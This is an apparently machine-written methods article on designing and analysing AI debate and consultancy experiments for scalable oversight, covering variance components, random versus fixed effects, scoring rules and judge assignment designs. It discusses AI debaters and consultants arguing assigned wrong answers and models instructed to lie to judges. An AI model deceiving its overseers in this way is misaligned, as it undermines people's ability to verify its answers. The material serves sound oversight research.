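# Separating debater, judge and question effects in oversight experiments

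## What a debate experiment measures and why its results vary

Scalable oversight is the study of how people, or weaker AI models, can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It is needed because developers rely heavily on human judgments of what language models write to train them, and a judge who cannot tell a true answer from one that merely sounds true will reward both. Researchers have therefore proposed protocols, which are rules for how a judge gets help in reaching an answer. They test these protocols on questions whose correct answers they already know, using a judge who knows less than the helper.

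The best-known protocol is debate, in which two debaters argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, hypothesizing that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. Experimenters usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline, intended to represent the worst case when a model learns from human feedback.

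Another baseline is the judge answering alone. For this baseline, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, gave their judges, which were large language models (LLMs), only the question and two possible answers. Without this comparison, a high score under debate may only mean that the judge already knew the answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, checked for this by asking each judge for an answer before the debate and again after it.

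A debate experiment usually measures judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the known correct answer. In the experiment of Michael and colleagues, with human debaters and human judges, accuracy was 84% under debate and 74% under consultancy. Later experiments mostly favour debate too, according to the summary in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). It is less clear how strongly these results support debate, because a consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat, as Kenton and colleagues concede. The gap of ten percentage points also depends on the debaters, judges and questions, not only on the protocol.

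### One question, from start to verdict

Michael and colleagues print the transcripts of one question under four set-ups: debate and consultancy, each with human experts and with GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, in the experts' place. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the science fiction story "The Cool War", sold small arms to the Cubans. The experts could read the story, but the judge could not. The correct answer, A, is that he wanted to use them as a scapegoat for his own plans. Answer B is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

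In the human debate, the judge starts at 50% for each answer, and the debaters write their openings without seeing each other's. Debater A quotes a passage about the arrest of two Cuban agents with a cache of small arms, and their complaint that a fat little Russian had framed them. In Debater B's main quotation, Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moves to 70% for B because A's evidence supposedly never mentioned arms. A protests that it did, and a turn later the judge admits the mistake, moves to 60% for A and asks how the framing worked. A replies that Pashkov took an invoice from the Cubans and left it in a stolen car, and that B's quotation comes from earlier in the story. The judge ends the debate at 99% for A, the correct answer, but would have chosen B if the debate had stopped after the openings.

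The human consultant had to argue for B. The judge demanded quotations through eleven speeches, suspected to the end that the consultant was hiding something, and settled on B at 60%. The GPT-4 consultant had to argue for A, and the judge was 99% sure of A after three speeches. In the debate between two GPT-4 debaters, the judge began at 60% for A on a hunch. The debaters kept quoting the same line at each other, and the judge called the exchange circular and ended it at 65% for A. Judge accuracy counts the 65% and 99% verdicts equally as correct.

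Three verdicts were right and one was wrong. Michael and colleagues say they cherry-picked these transcripts, so they can't show how often each protocol works. Four transcripts drawn at random would have been nearly as hard to interpret, though. Between the two consultancies, the consultant, the side the consultant argued for and the judge all changed, the last because nobody judged the same story twice.

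### What could have changed the verdict

Rerunning the human debate with a different question could change the result, because the new question might be easier or have no good answer. Michael and colleagues trace 13% of the wrong verdicts in human debates to bad questions. The kind of question also matters. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat the judge answering alone on tasks where only the debaters could read the source text, but results were mixed on tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

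Results may also depend on the debaters' skill. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges' accuracy fell from 84% to 78% under debate and rose from 74% to 80% under consultancy. Neither difference was statistically significant, but if the pattern is real, more skilful experts make judges more accurate in a debate and less accurate in a consultancy.

Results also vary with the side each expert argued. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived their judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 lied so poorly that judges were correct more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). The order of speaking can matter too. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge depended on whether the debater with the correct answer spoke first.

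Rerunning a debate produces a new transcript even when the question, the debaters and their sides stay the same. In a rerun, Debater A might not think of the invoice in the stolen car. This kind of miss is common. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to make good use of important evidence.

Results can also vary with the judge. In Michael and colleagues' study, the two best judges got all 36 of their human debates right, while some others made mistakes. Carro and colleagues had several LLMs judge debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% before the debate to 90% after it, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance (p = .068). In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) make the general point that replacing the LLM judge can change a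 score even when the responses stay the same.

The last source of variation is chance in the judge's own decision. The judge who overlooked the word "arms" might have noticed it on another day. An LLM judge can also give different verdicts on the same transcript, because it normally picks its words partly at random, but this variation may be small compared with the differences between judges. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which is not about debate, the variance between two runs of one LLM judge was about one-thirteenth of the variance between judges. Human judges may well be less consistent than LLM judges.

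### Main effects, interactions and variance components

A made-up example shows how to separate such influences. Three judges each decide the same four questions once, and each verdict is scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Judge B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Judge C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
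| Question's average | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.58 |

Judges and questions are factors here, meaning sources of variation that the experimenter samples or sets. A judge's main effect is that judge's average minus the overall average. It is +0.17 for judge A and −0.08 for B and C. Questions have larger main effects, calculated the same way. Their averages range from 0 to 1, compared with 0.50 to 0.75 for judges, so knowing the question helps predict a verdict in this table more than knowing the judge does.

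Judges B and C have the same average but disagree on two of the four questions, 2 and 3. Main effects cannot account for this disagreement, because they predict 0.58 for both judges on both questions, while the actual verdicts are 1 and 0 for B and 0 and 1 for C. A difference that depends on the combination of judge and question is an interaction.

We can compare the sizes of these effects on a common scale by squaring each verdict's distance from the overall average and adding up the twelve squares. The total divides exactly into a part associated with the questions (54%), a part associated with the judges (6%) and a remainder (40%). A variance component is the corresponding quantity for the whole population that the judges and questions came from, namely the part of the total variance in outcomes that is due to one factor or one interaction. Estimating the components from the shares in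 a small table takes some further arithmetic.

The table can't show how much of the 40% is interaction and how much is chance. B may be good at questions like question 2 and C at questions like question 3, or both may have been guessing on those two questions. With only one verdict in each cell, both explanations fit the table equally well, and only repetition can separate them. If B judged question 2 ten times and was always right, while C was always wrong, guessing could be ruled out. If each were right about half the time, there would be no sign of an interaction. A debate experiment can repeat either the judgment or the whole debate. Showing the judge the same transcript again isolates chance in the judge's decision, whereas holding a new debate on the same question also brings in variation between transcripts. Human judges can rarely do either without being influenced by what they remember,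 especially when they learn the correct answer after each session, as in the experiment by Michael and colleagues.

Interactions with the protocol matter most because they determine how far a result carries over to other judges and debaters. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses one pair of advisers to compare debate with a protocol in which the advisers work through their disagreement step by step towards a consensus. The new protocol came out 6.3% ahead of debate with the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% behind with two stronger ones, so averaging over the three judges shows almost no difference. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried five pairings of a debater model with a weaker judge model. Debate clearly beat consultancy in three pairings and made no measurable difference in two. They think debate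 helps when the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge actually checks the critic's claims. This may be right, but the five results alone can't show how much was due to the debater or the judge, because every pairing changed both.

### Crossed and nested, random and fixed

Two factors are crossed when every member of one occurs with every member of the other, as the judges and questions do in the table. A factor is nested in another when each of its members occurs with only one member of the other. The questions used by Michael and colleagues are nested in stories because each belongs to a single story.

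An experimenter treats a factor as random when its members represent a larger population they want to draw conclusions about. They treat it as fixed when its members are the only ones of interest, as when a company wants to know about the one judge model it intends to use.

Ronald Fisher developed the analysis of variance, which splits variance by source, in the 1920s. Educational testing adopted the idea because test scores, like debate verdicts, have several sources of variation. They depend on the examiner and the exam questions as well as the pupil. Classical test theory combined all sources of error into a single term. In 1963 Lee Cronbach, who had published the test reliability formula coefficient alpha in 1951 (discussed in Cronbach and Shavelson (2004), *My Current Thoughts on Coefficient Alpha and Successor Procedures*), introduced generalizability theory with Nageswari Rajaratnam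 and Goldine Gleser. It gives each source of error its own term, estimates the variance components and uses them to plan later measurements. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), works through a writing test in which raters mark several essays by each person. Differences between raters account for a variance of 0.02, while the interaction between persons and essay topics accounts for 0.15, so in that example adding a second topic would make the score more reliable than adding a second rater would.

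### Why 1,000 verdicts can be worth 69

The same theory explains why a large number of verdicts can still give an imprecise estimate. Suppose ten judges each decide 20 questions five times, each time on a new transcript from the same pair of debaters, for a total of 1,000 verdicts. According to NCME's module, each variance component shrinks only with the number of conditions sampled for it. The judge component is divided by 10, the question component by 20, and their interaction by the 200 judge-question combinations. Only the variation that is new to each verdict is divided by 1,000.

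At 75% accuracy, the variance of a single verdict is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The split below is hypothetical but not extreme.

| Source | Assumed variance | Divided by | Contribution to the variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.0300 | 20 | 0.00150 |
| Judges | 0.0100 | 10 | 0.00100 |
| Judge-by-question interaction | 0.0200 | 200 | 0.00010 |
| Transcripts and chance | 0.1275 | 1,000 | 0.00013 |
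| Total | 0.1875 | | 0.00273 |

The square root of the last figure is the standard error of the measured accuracy, 5.2 percentage points. This is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy in the whole population of judges and questions. For 1,000 independent verdicts, each from a new judge on a new question, it would be 1.4 points. These 1,000 verdicts therefore give an estimate only as precise as about 69 independent ones would, even though questions and judges together make up only about a fifth of the variance of a single verdict. Collecting ten times as many verdicts from the same judges on the same questions would lower the standard error only to 5.1 points. Yang and colleagues similarly found that juries made of repeated samples from an LLM judge added little when the samples tended to make the same mistakes.

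Real experiments fall between the two extremes. Michael and colleagues treated all their sessions as independent in their significance tests. They note that this is not strictly true, because they drew several questions from each story, held more than one debate on some questions, and had a different mix of participants in each setting. Carro and colleagues showed each human judge only one debate or consultancy, but their 507 judges shared 100 pairs of statements on ten topics. If some topics are harder than others, the variance due to topic is divided by only ten.

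## Deciding which debaters, judges and questions the result should speak for

Imagine an experiment that compares debate with consultancy, using five LLM judges. Each judge decides its own random set of 200 questions, once under each protocol. Debate raises accuracy by 11, 8, 6 and 3 percentage points for four of the judges and lowers it by 3 for the fifth, so the average gain is 5 points. (The figures are invented.)

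If the experimenters only want to claim that debate helped these five judge models, they can treat the judges as fixed and the questions and debates as samples that could have turned out differently. If a judge's verdicts under the two protocols disagree on about 30% of questions, the standard error is 3.9 points for each judge's gain and 1.7 points for the average gain. The 95% confidence interval for the average gain runs from 1.6 to 8.4 points, so the experimenters can claim that debate helped these judges on average.

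To claim that debate helps judges like these, the experimenters also have to allow for the other judges they might have picked. They then have to calculate the standard error from the spread of the five judges' gains, which makes it 2.4 points. Five judges are too few to estimate that spread precisely, which widens the interval further, to between −1.6 and 11.6 points. The 2,000 verdicts are therefore enough to establish that debate helped these five judges, but not to settle whether it helps judges like them.

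More questions would only partly fix this. Roughly half the variance among the five judges' gains is noise that more questions would average out, and the rest reflects real differences in how much debate helps each judge. With unlimited questions, the standard error would fall to zero for a result about these five judges, but only to about 1.6 points for a result about similar judges in general.

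### Clark's argument and the main objection to it

Psychologists have argued about this choice since the 1960s, mostly as it applies to the words used in language experiments. In a typical experiment, participants responded to a list of words, and the researchers treated the participants as random but the words as fixed. Edmund Coleman objected to this in 1964, and Herbert Clark made the objection famous in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). Such an analysis supports conclusions about new participants only if they see the same words, but researchers presented their results as facts about language.

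Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate the point with two possible titles for one brain-imaging paper. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak"; in the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Nearly every researcher would prefer the second title, but an analysis that treats the words as fixed supports only the first. Of 100 brain-imaging experiments they reviewed, 63 used several stimuli, such as words or faces, and clearly required conclusions about other stimuli too. They knew of no study in their field that had treated both participants and stimuli as random.

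In their simulations, the overstatement grew with more participants and shrank with more stimuli. With 16 participants, 64 stimuli and moderate variation between stimuli, allowing for that variation reduced the standardized effect by 17% on average. With 64 participants and 16 stimuli, it reduced the effect by 67%. So experimenters who keep recruiting judges for the same few questions and ignore the variation between questions will get more misleading results and risk many more false positives than they intended.

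The main objection is that hardly anyone draws words, or debate questions, at random from a defined population. Researchers pick them because they are available or seem suitable, so it is unclear what population a calculation based on random sampling describes. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, criticizes earlier papers on method for implicitly assuming that any set of stimuli is a random sample. Simonsohn prefers to choose a few stimuli carefully, to rule out other explanations of an effect, and then look at the result for each one. The separate results matter because large effects in opposite directions can average to zero. In one study that Simonsohn reanalysed, participants chose Black partners for a task about equally often (22% and 23%) whether the partner's pose in a photograph was expansive or constricted, but they chose one partner 47% of the time in the constricted pose and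 only 13% in the expansive one.

Psychologists don't draw their participants at random either. They test whoever signs up, and still treat participants as random because a replication would use different people. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* applies the same standard to stimuli and recommends that a replication use a "new but comparable" sample of them. Whether to treat questions as random therefore depends less on how the experimenters found them than on whether they would accept a different set as a repeat of the same experiment. If they would, the error bar should include variation between questions. Leaving it out replaces the doubtful assumption that the questions are like a random sample with the worse assumption that other questions would have given the same average. *The generalizability crisis* extends this criticism to tasks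 and research sites, which researchers also want to generalize over but rarely treat as random.

This reply seems right insofar as the wider interval is the better one. But that interval only accounts for chance in which comparable questions were drawn. If the experimenters happened to favour questions that suit debate, the interval will be centred on the wrong value, even if the analysis treats questions as random. Looking at the result for each question, as Simonsohn recommends, might at least reveal this bias.

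### Applying the choice to judges, questions and debaters

Human judges nearly always stand in for other people, so experimenters should treat judge effects as random. The judges represent people recruited, trained and paid in the same way, so a result from crowd workers may not carry over to the specialists a developer would hire.

The population is harder to define for LLM judges, because only a few are good and those few resemble each other. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine LLM judges score the answers of 42 AI systems from 0 to 5, and calculated how reliable one judge's scores could become with unlimited questions. Reliability here is the share of the variance in the systems' scores that comes from differences between the systems, rather than from one judge's particular liking for some of them. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, the limit was 0.60 with all nine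 judges as the population. It rose to 0.80 when Anand dropped three judges that nobody would choose for a real panel: a deliberately weak one, an outdated one and a duplicate. The number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions fell from 25 to 5. A claim about "LLM judges" is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenters say which judges it covers.

Anand points out that even the six remaining judges were not independent draws from a population. They came from two companies, with three levels of capability each. In a repeat with five open-weight judges, disagreement was about twice as large between model families as within them. With a handful of LLM judges, it is probably best to treat them as fixed, name them and report the result for each. Rotating a fixed panel across the questions can balance the judges' influence, but it doesn't make the panel a sample from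 a wider population. Experimenters who want to draw conclusions about other judges can treat capability as a fixed factor and check whether the gain from debate changes as judges get stronger.

Questions from one benchmark are usually a random effect, but the benchmark is a fixed one, so the result applies to other questions that the benchmark's makers could have written and not to other kinds of task. Kenton and colleagues found mixed results across tasks, which suggests that this restriction matters. Selecting questions also changes the population that the result applies to. Anand built one set by keeping the questions on which systems' scores differed most, and in a small pilot this raised the variance between systems from 0.003 to 0.70. Experimenters have a good reason to keep only questions that the judge can't answer alone, but their result then applies only to questions of that kind.

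If an experiment uses only one debater model, that model has to be treated as a fixed effect, even if the experimenters want to draw conclusions about other models. With one model, such as Claude Opus 4.5 in Carro and colleagues' debates, experimenters can't measure variation between debater models or separate the effect of debate in general from the effect of debate as conducted by that model. Running thousands more debates between copies of it would make the estimate for that model very precise but provide no information about other debaters.

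### The object of measurement

Experimenters can use the same verdicts to compare protocols, find the best judges, rank debaters or sort questions by difficulty. In generalizability theory, the object of measurement is whatever they want to tell apart. Differences between the objects are the signal, and error comes from chance and from the objects' interactions with the random factors.

Judges B and C in the previous section disagreed on questions 2 and 3. For anyone ranking the judges, this disagreement is error, because a different selection of questions could have put either judge ahead. But it doesn't distort a comparison of protocols if B and C each decide both questions under both protocols, because each judge's strengths and weaknesses then raise or lower the two averages equally. Anand treated AI systems as the object of measurement, and notes that earlier applications of generalizability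 theory to LLM evaluation had used individual items instead. Those studies could show how well judges distinguish good answers from bad ones, but not how well a benchmark distinguishes between systems.

The choice of questions also depends on whether the experimenters want to rank protocols or measure accuracy under one of them. If they want to know whether debate beats consultancy, question difficulty cancels out as long as both protocols use the same questions. But an easy set will mislead them about whether accuracy under debate exceeds 90%. The earlier calculation, in which 1,000 verdicts were only as informative as 69 independent ones, was for accuracy under a single protocol, so it included all the variation in question difficulty.

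Changing a factor from random to fixed moves variance from error to signal. Huebner, Skar and Huang illustrate this in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* with 419 texts by Norwegian schoolchildren, which two raters marked on eight scales such as spelling and organization. Some pupils do better on some scales than on others. If the eight scales are a sample of the many that could have been used, this unevenness is error, because other scales would have favoured other pupils. If only these eight scales matter, a pupil's average over them is what the test is meant to measure, and the unevenness becomes part of the pupil's true score. Reliability then goes up although every mark is the same, but the higher figure is correct only for claims about these eight scales.

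### A model for one verdict

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, write down a model for experiments in which participants respond to stimuli under two conditions. In a debate experiment the participants are judges, the stimuli are questions and the conditions are protocols. Adding debaters and transcripts gives the following model for one verdict, Y, scored 1 or 0 as before:

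Y = μ + P + D + J + Q + PD + PJ + PQ + DJ + DQ + JQ + T + e

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | The overall average accuracy |
| P | How much this protocol raises or lowers accuracy on average |
| D | How much more accurate judges are with this debater pair than with others |
| J | How accurate this judge is compared with other judges |
| Q | How easy this question is |
| PD | How much more this protocol helps when this pair is arguing |
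| PJ | How much more this protocol helps this judge than other judges |
| PQ | How much more this protocol helps on this question than on others |
| DJ | How well this judge does with this pair in particular, perhaps because their style suits the judge |
| DQ | How well judges do when this pair argues this question, perhaps because the pair knows the subject |
| JQ | How well this judge does on this question in particular, perhaps through knowing the subject |
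| T | How helpful this transcript is compared with reruns of the same debate |
| e | What remains: chance in the judge's decision, and effects of combinations of three or more factors |

Protocol is a fixed effect because the experimenters care about the specific protocols they chose. Each of the other factors can be fixed or random. Any interaction term can be negative, for instance when a protocol that helps most judges confuses a particular judge.

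A consultancy has only one adviser, so D needs a definition that works for both consultancy and debate. The simplest solution is to have copies of one model play both debaters and the consultant. T can be separated from e only if several judges read the same transcript, or one judge reads it several times. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the judges asked questions during the debate, which made every transcript specific to one judge.

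Only some of these terms affect a comparison of protocols. If every judge, question and debater pair appears under both protocols in the same combinations, D, J, Q, DJ, DQ and JQ add the same amount to both averages and cancel in the difference. PJ, PQ and PD remain and limit the comparison. Judd and colleagues reach the same result for their fully crossed design, where only residual error and interactions with the condition contribute to the standard error.

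Writing σ² for a variance component, and assuming that all the factors are random, the variance of the measured difference between two protocols is

2 × (σ²PJ ÷ judges + σ²PQ ÷ questions + σ²PD ÷ debater pairs + σ²T ÷ transcripts + σ²e ÷ verdicts),

where the numbers of transcripts and verdicts are those under each protocol. The 2 is there because each protocol contributes its own share of every term.

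In the five-judge example, the true variance between judges in how much debate helps them (twice σ²PJ) is 13.5 squared percentage points. Dividing by five judges and taking the square root gives the 1.6 points of standard error that adding questions cannot remove. Suppose that all the debates came from one debater pair, and that how well debate works varies as much between pairs as between judges. The PD term is then divided by one, so it adds the full 13.5 to the squared standard error. For a claim about judges and debaters like these, the standard error rises from 2.4 to 4.4 points. The experimenters could not detect this from their data, because variation between pairs cannot be estimated from a single pair.

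If the researchers treat the five judges as fixed, σ²PJ drops out of the formula. The average of the five PJ terms then counts as part of the effect of debate, just as the pupils' unevenness became part of their true scores.

### Which outcome to use for Y

Y can be a measure other than accuracy. Michael and colleagues' judges gave probabilities, and the verdicts on the spy question look quite different depending on how one scores them.

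| Verdict | Accuracy | Probability given to the right answer | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 1 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4 debate | 1 | 0.65 | 0.12 | −0.43 |
| Human consultancy | 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.92 |

Unlike accuracy, the probability given to the right answer reflects how sure the judge was, but it rewards exaggeration. A judge who is 65% sure averages 0.65 by reporting 100%, and only 0.55 by reporting 65%. With a proper score, judges do best on average by reporting what they believe. The Brier score, here the squared distance between the probability given to the right answer and 1, is proper, and so is the log score, the logarithm of that probability. The Brier score is safer because the log score penalizes confident mistakes severely. A judge who gives the right answer a probability of 1% gets a log score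 of −4.6, and one who gives it 0% gets minus infinity, so a few such verdicts can dominate every variance component.

The form of the judge's response can also change how much judges seem to disagree. When Anand's judges picked the better of two answers instead of scoring each answer from 0 to 5, the interaction between systems and judges fell to about a seventieth of the variance between systems. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Asking judges for probabilities in a debate experiment may bring some of the disagreement back, since two equally confident judges may report 99% and 80%. Experimenters who collect probabilities can also analyse the plain verdicts and check whether the judge terms differ much between the two analyses.

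### Accuracy or the incentive to be honest

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure, and that a protocol should make honesty the better strategy for the AI system. Its example is a hypothetical protocol called OpenTrust, in which the system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of school maths problems, so OpenTrust would get high accuracy without any oversight. However, it would offer no protection against a system that lied.

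They propose measuring the agent score difference instead. Let h be the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the system argues for it, and l the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the system argues for that. The agent score difference is log h − log l. If h is 0.8 and l is 0.6, the difference is 0.29, and the system does better by being honest. Under OpenTrust, h and l are both 1, so the difference is zero. In a debate between copies of one model that speak simultaneously, the transcript is the same whichever debater counts as the system, so l is 1 − h and the measure depends only on the probability the judge gives to the right answer.

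On 100 maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and five versions of the arguing system, debate gave the strongest incentive to be honest. Consultancy gave a weaker incentive than having the judge answer alone. These results come from one judge model, so they apply only to GPT-4o-mini. The dishonest systems were instructed to lie, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on how well models can simulate dishonesty.

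Their argument is convincing when the system chooses its own answer, but much less so when the experimenters assign the sides. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a Brier version of their measure for the results to avoid infinite values, and the formula they print for it simplifies to 2(h − l). If a consultant argues for each answer half the time, the average probability the judge gives to the right answer is ½ + ½(h − l). Both quantities depend only on h − l and increase with it, so they rank protocols in the same order. The second formula also gives the judge's accuracy if h and l are the shares of verdicts that the consultant wins when honest and when lying. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 consultants won 74% of verdicts when honest and 13% when lying. That 61-point difference gives an accuracy of about 80%, which is what they reported. With assigned sides, OpenTrust would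 get 50%, no better than guessing.

The log version can rank protocols differently because it depends on the ratio of h to l. Raising the judge's belief from 0.1 to 0.2 by being honest counts for much more than raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. Whether that is desirable depends on how developers would turn the judge's probabilities into rewards during training.

Accuracy is easy to understand, requires no theory of the AI system's objective, and is the natural outcome to measure when people use a protocol to decide whether to believe an answer. It seems a reasonable default as long as the experimenters assign each side equally often. They should also report accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants, which takes no extra verdicts and shows how often lying succeeds. In the model, this means adding a fixed term for the side the consultant argued, along with its interactions. The interaction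 between side and question is worth checking because lying may work better than honesty on some questions even when honesty works better on average.

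## Assigning debaters and judges to questions

The formula for comparing two protocols assumes that every judge decides every question under both, which cancels the effects of judges' skill and questions' difficulty. Human judges remember the questions they have judged, so experiments with people need a different design. Every alternative leaves more of the variance components confounded with one another.

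Suppose an experimenter can pay for 800 verdicts to compare debate with consultancy, with one model doing all the arguing. There are four main designs:

- Crossed: 20 judges each decide 20 questions under both protocols.
- Rotated: 20 judges each decide 40 questions once, half under debate and half under consultancy. The halves differ from judge to judge, so that every question gets ten verdicts under each protocol.
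- Separate judges: ten judges decide 40 questions under debate, and ten others decide the same 40 under consultancy.
- One verdict per judge: 800 judges each decide one question under one protocol, with ten judges for each combination of 40 questions and two protocols.

Judd and colleagues work out which variance components experimenters can estimate separately under designs like these, and which they can estimate only as a sum. The table uses the same letters as the model for one verdict: J for judges, Q for questions, P for protocol, T for transcripts and e for the residual. The standard errors are calculated from invented variances. Those for questions (0.03), judges (0.01) and their interaction (0.02) are the same as in the earlier 1,000-verdict example. The others are 0.002 for PJ, 0.005 for PQ and 0.1205 for transcripts and chance.

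| Design | Estimated separately | Mixed together | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | J, Q, JQ, PJ, PQ | T + e | 3.6 points |
| Rotated | J, Q, PJ, PQ | JQ + T + e | 3.4 points |
| Separate judges | Q, PQ | J + PJ; JQ + T + e | 5.8 points |
| One verdict per judge | Q, PQ | J + PJ + JQ + T + e | 3.2 points |

When each protocol has its own judges, differences in the judges' general skill no longer cancel out of the comparison. If the ten debate judges happen to be better than the ten consultancy judges, debate will look better than it is. Differences between judges make up about 70% of the variance in this design. Random assignment stops this error from favouring either protocol on average, but doesn't make it smaller. Without random assignment, the comparison is also biased, for instance if the experienced judges get the debates.

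Rotation does slightly better than full crossing here because each judge decides each question once instead of twice, so the same 800 verdicts cover 40 questions instead of 20. This more than makes up for the judge-by-question interaction, which no longer cancels because a judge who happens to know a question's subject helps only the protocol under which they judge it.

Collecting one verdict from each of 800 judges gives the smallest error, because the differences between judges average out almost completely. It also prevents judges from carrying habits from one protocol to the other. But the experimenters have to recruit and train 800 people, and they learn almost nothing about how much judges differ, because a single mistake could be typical of that judge or a fluke. Carro and colleagues used this design with 507 people.

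### Why people can judge a question only once

A judge who has seen a debate on a question has read the best quotations for both answers, and will remember them if a consultant later argues for one of those answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where judges answered questions about science fiction stories they could not read. They excluded every question their human judges had already seen, and any other question about the same stories. This left 200 questions for all their experiments with people. Their LLM judges, however, could answer the same questions in every experiment.

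This constraint does not normally apply to LLM judges, because they start each call with no memory of earlier ones. They can therefore be used in the crossed design, though it requires more calls. This only works if each verdict comes from a new conversation, because an LLM that judges several transcripts in one conversation can be influenced by the earlier ones, just as a person can.

A judge can give a second verdict on the same question if the second protocol only adds to the first. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) had judges give one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments. Carro and colleagues likewise collected verdicts before and after a debate. Both verdicts come from the same judge on the same question, so J, Q and JQ cancel in the comparison. But the order can't be reversed, and a judge who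 has committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. Experimenters could check for this reluctance by having another group give only the final verdict.

### A rotated design with human judges

Khan and colleagues compared static and interactive versions of debate and consultancy. The judge read a finished transcript in the static versions and could comment or ask questions after each round in the interactive ones. GPT-4-Turbo played all the debaters and consultants. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy of the model picked the most persuasive one.

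They assigned protocols to questions with Latin squares. For four judges and four questions, such a square could look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Static debate | Static consultancy | Interactive debate | Interactive consultancy |
| Judge B | Static consultancy | Interactive debate | Interactive consultancy | Static debate |
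| Judge C | Interactive debate | Interactive consultancy | Static debate | Static consultancy |
| Judge D | Interactive consultancy | Static debate | Static consultancy | Interactive debate |

Each protocol is used once with every judge and once with every question, so neither a good judge nor an easy question gives any protocol an advantage.

The researchers recruited 30 people and trained them for a week. After another week of trial questions, they kept 21, based on how often each person agreed with the others and how well they explained their verdicts. They avoided selecting on accuracy because debate is meant for situations where nobody knows the correct answers. The 21 judges then received 47 test questions each and gave 953 of the 987 possible verdicts, with four to eight for each combination of question and protocol. They were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Debate's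 lead was statistically significant in both the static (p = 0.001) and interactive (p = 0.048) versions, and judges were equally accurate in the two versions of debate.

Judges differed less in accuracy under debate than under consultancy. The extra variation under consultancy came from cases where the consultant argued for the wrong answer. When the consultant argued for the right answer, judges varied about as much as in debates. Accuracy also varied less between questions under debate, but this difference was weaker. Experimenters should therefore consider estimating the variance between judges separately for each protocol, since the model for one verdict assumes that it is the same under both.

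Part of this spread is noise, though, because each judge faced only about 11 lying consultants. A judge who catches 70% of them in the long run would typically score about 14 points above or below that in a sample of 11. This noise is smaller when accuracy is close to 100%, so consultancy would have shown somewhat more spread than debate even if all the judges had been equally good. On the other hand, dropping the people who agreed least with the rest probably made the remaining judges more alike than an unselected group would be.

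### Transcripts as a factor

Khan and colleagues generated a new transcript for every human judge, even in the static protocols. So when two judges disagreed about a question, one may have been more careful or may have read a better debate. The researchers found that pooling several verdicts on a question raised accuracy, but could not say whether this averaged out the judges' mistakes or the debaters'.

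Giving each transcript to several judges helps separate differences between transcripts from differences between judges. Suppose nine of ten judges pick the correct answer after reading a debate, but only four of ten other judges do so after reading a rerun of the same debate. The two transcripts probably differ in how helpful they are. Disagreement among the ten judges who read the same transcript must come from the judges or from chance. Experimenters therefore need at least two transcripts for some questions, and at least two judges for each of those transcripts.

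Sharing transcripts makes the comparison of protocols less precise, because there are fewer transcripts to average over. Suppose transcripts account for 0.04 of the 0.1205 in the rotated example. With a new transcript for every verdict, the standard error is 3.4 points. If all ten judges of a question under one protocol read the same transcript, it rises to 5.4 points. If the experimenters share transcripts on only ten of the 40 questions, with two transcripts per protocol and five judges for each, and use a new transcript for every verdict on the other 30, the standard error is 3.7 points, and they can still estimate how much transcripts matter.

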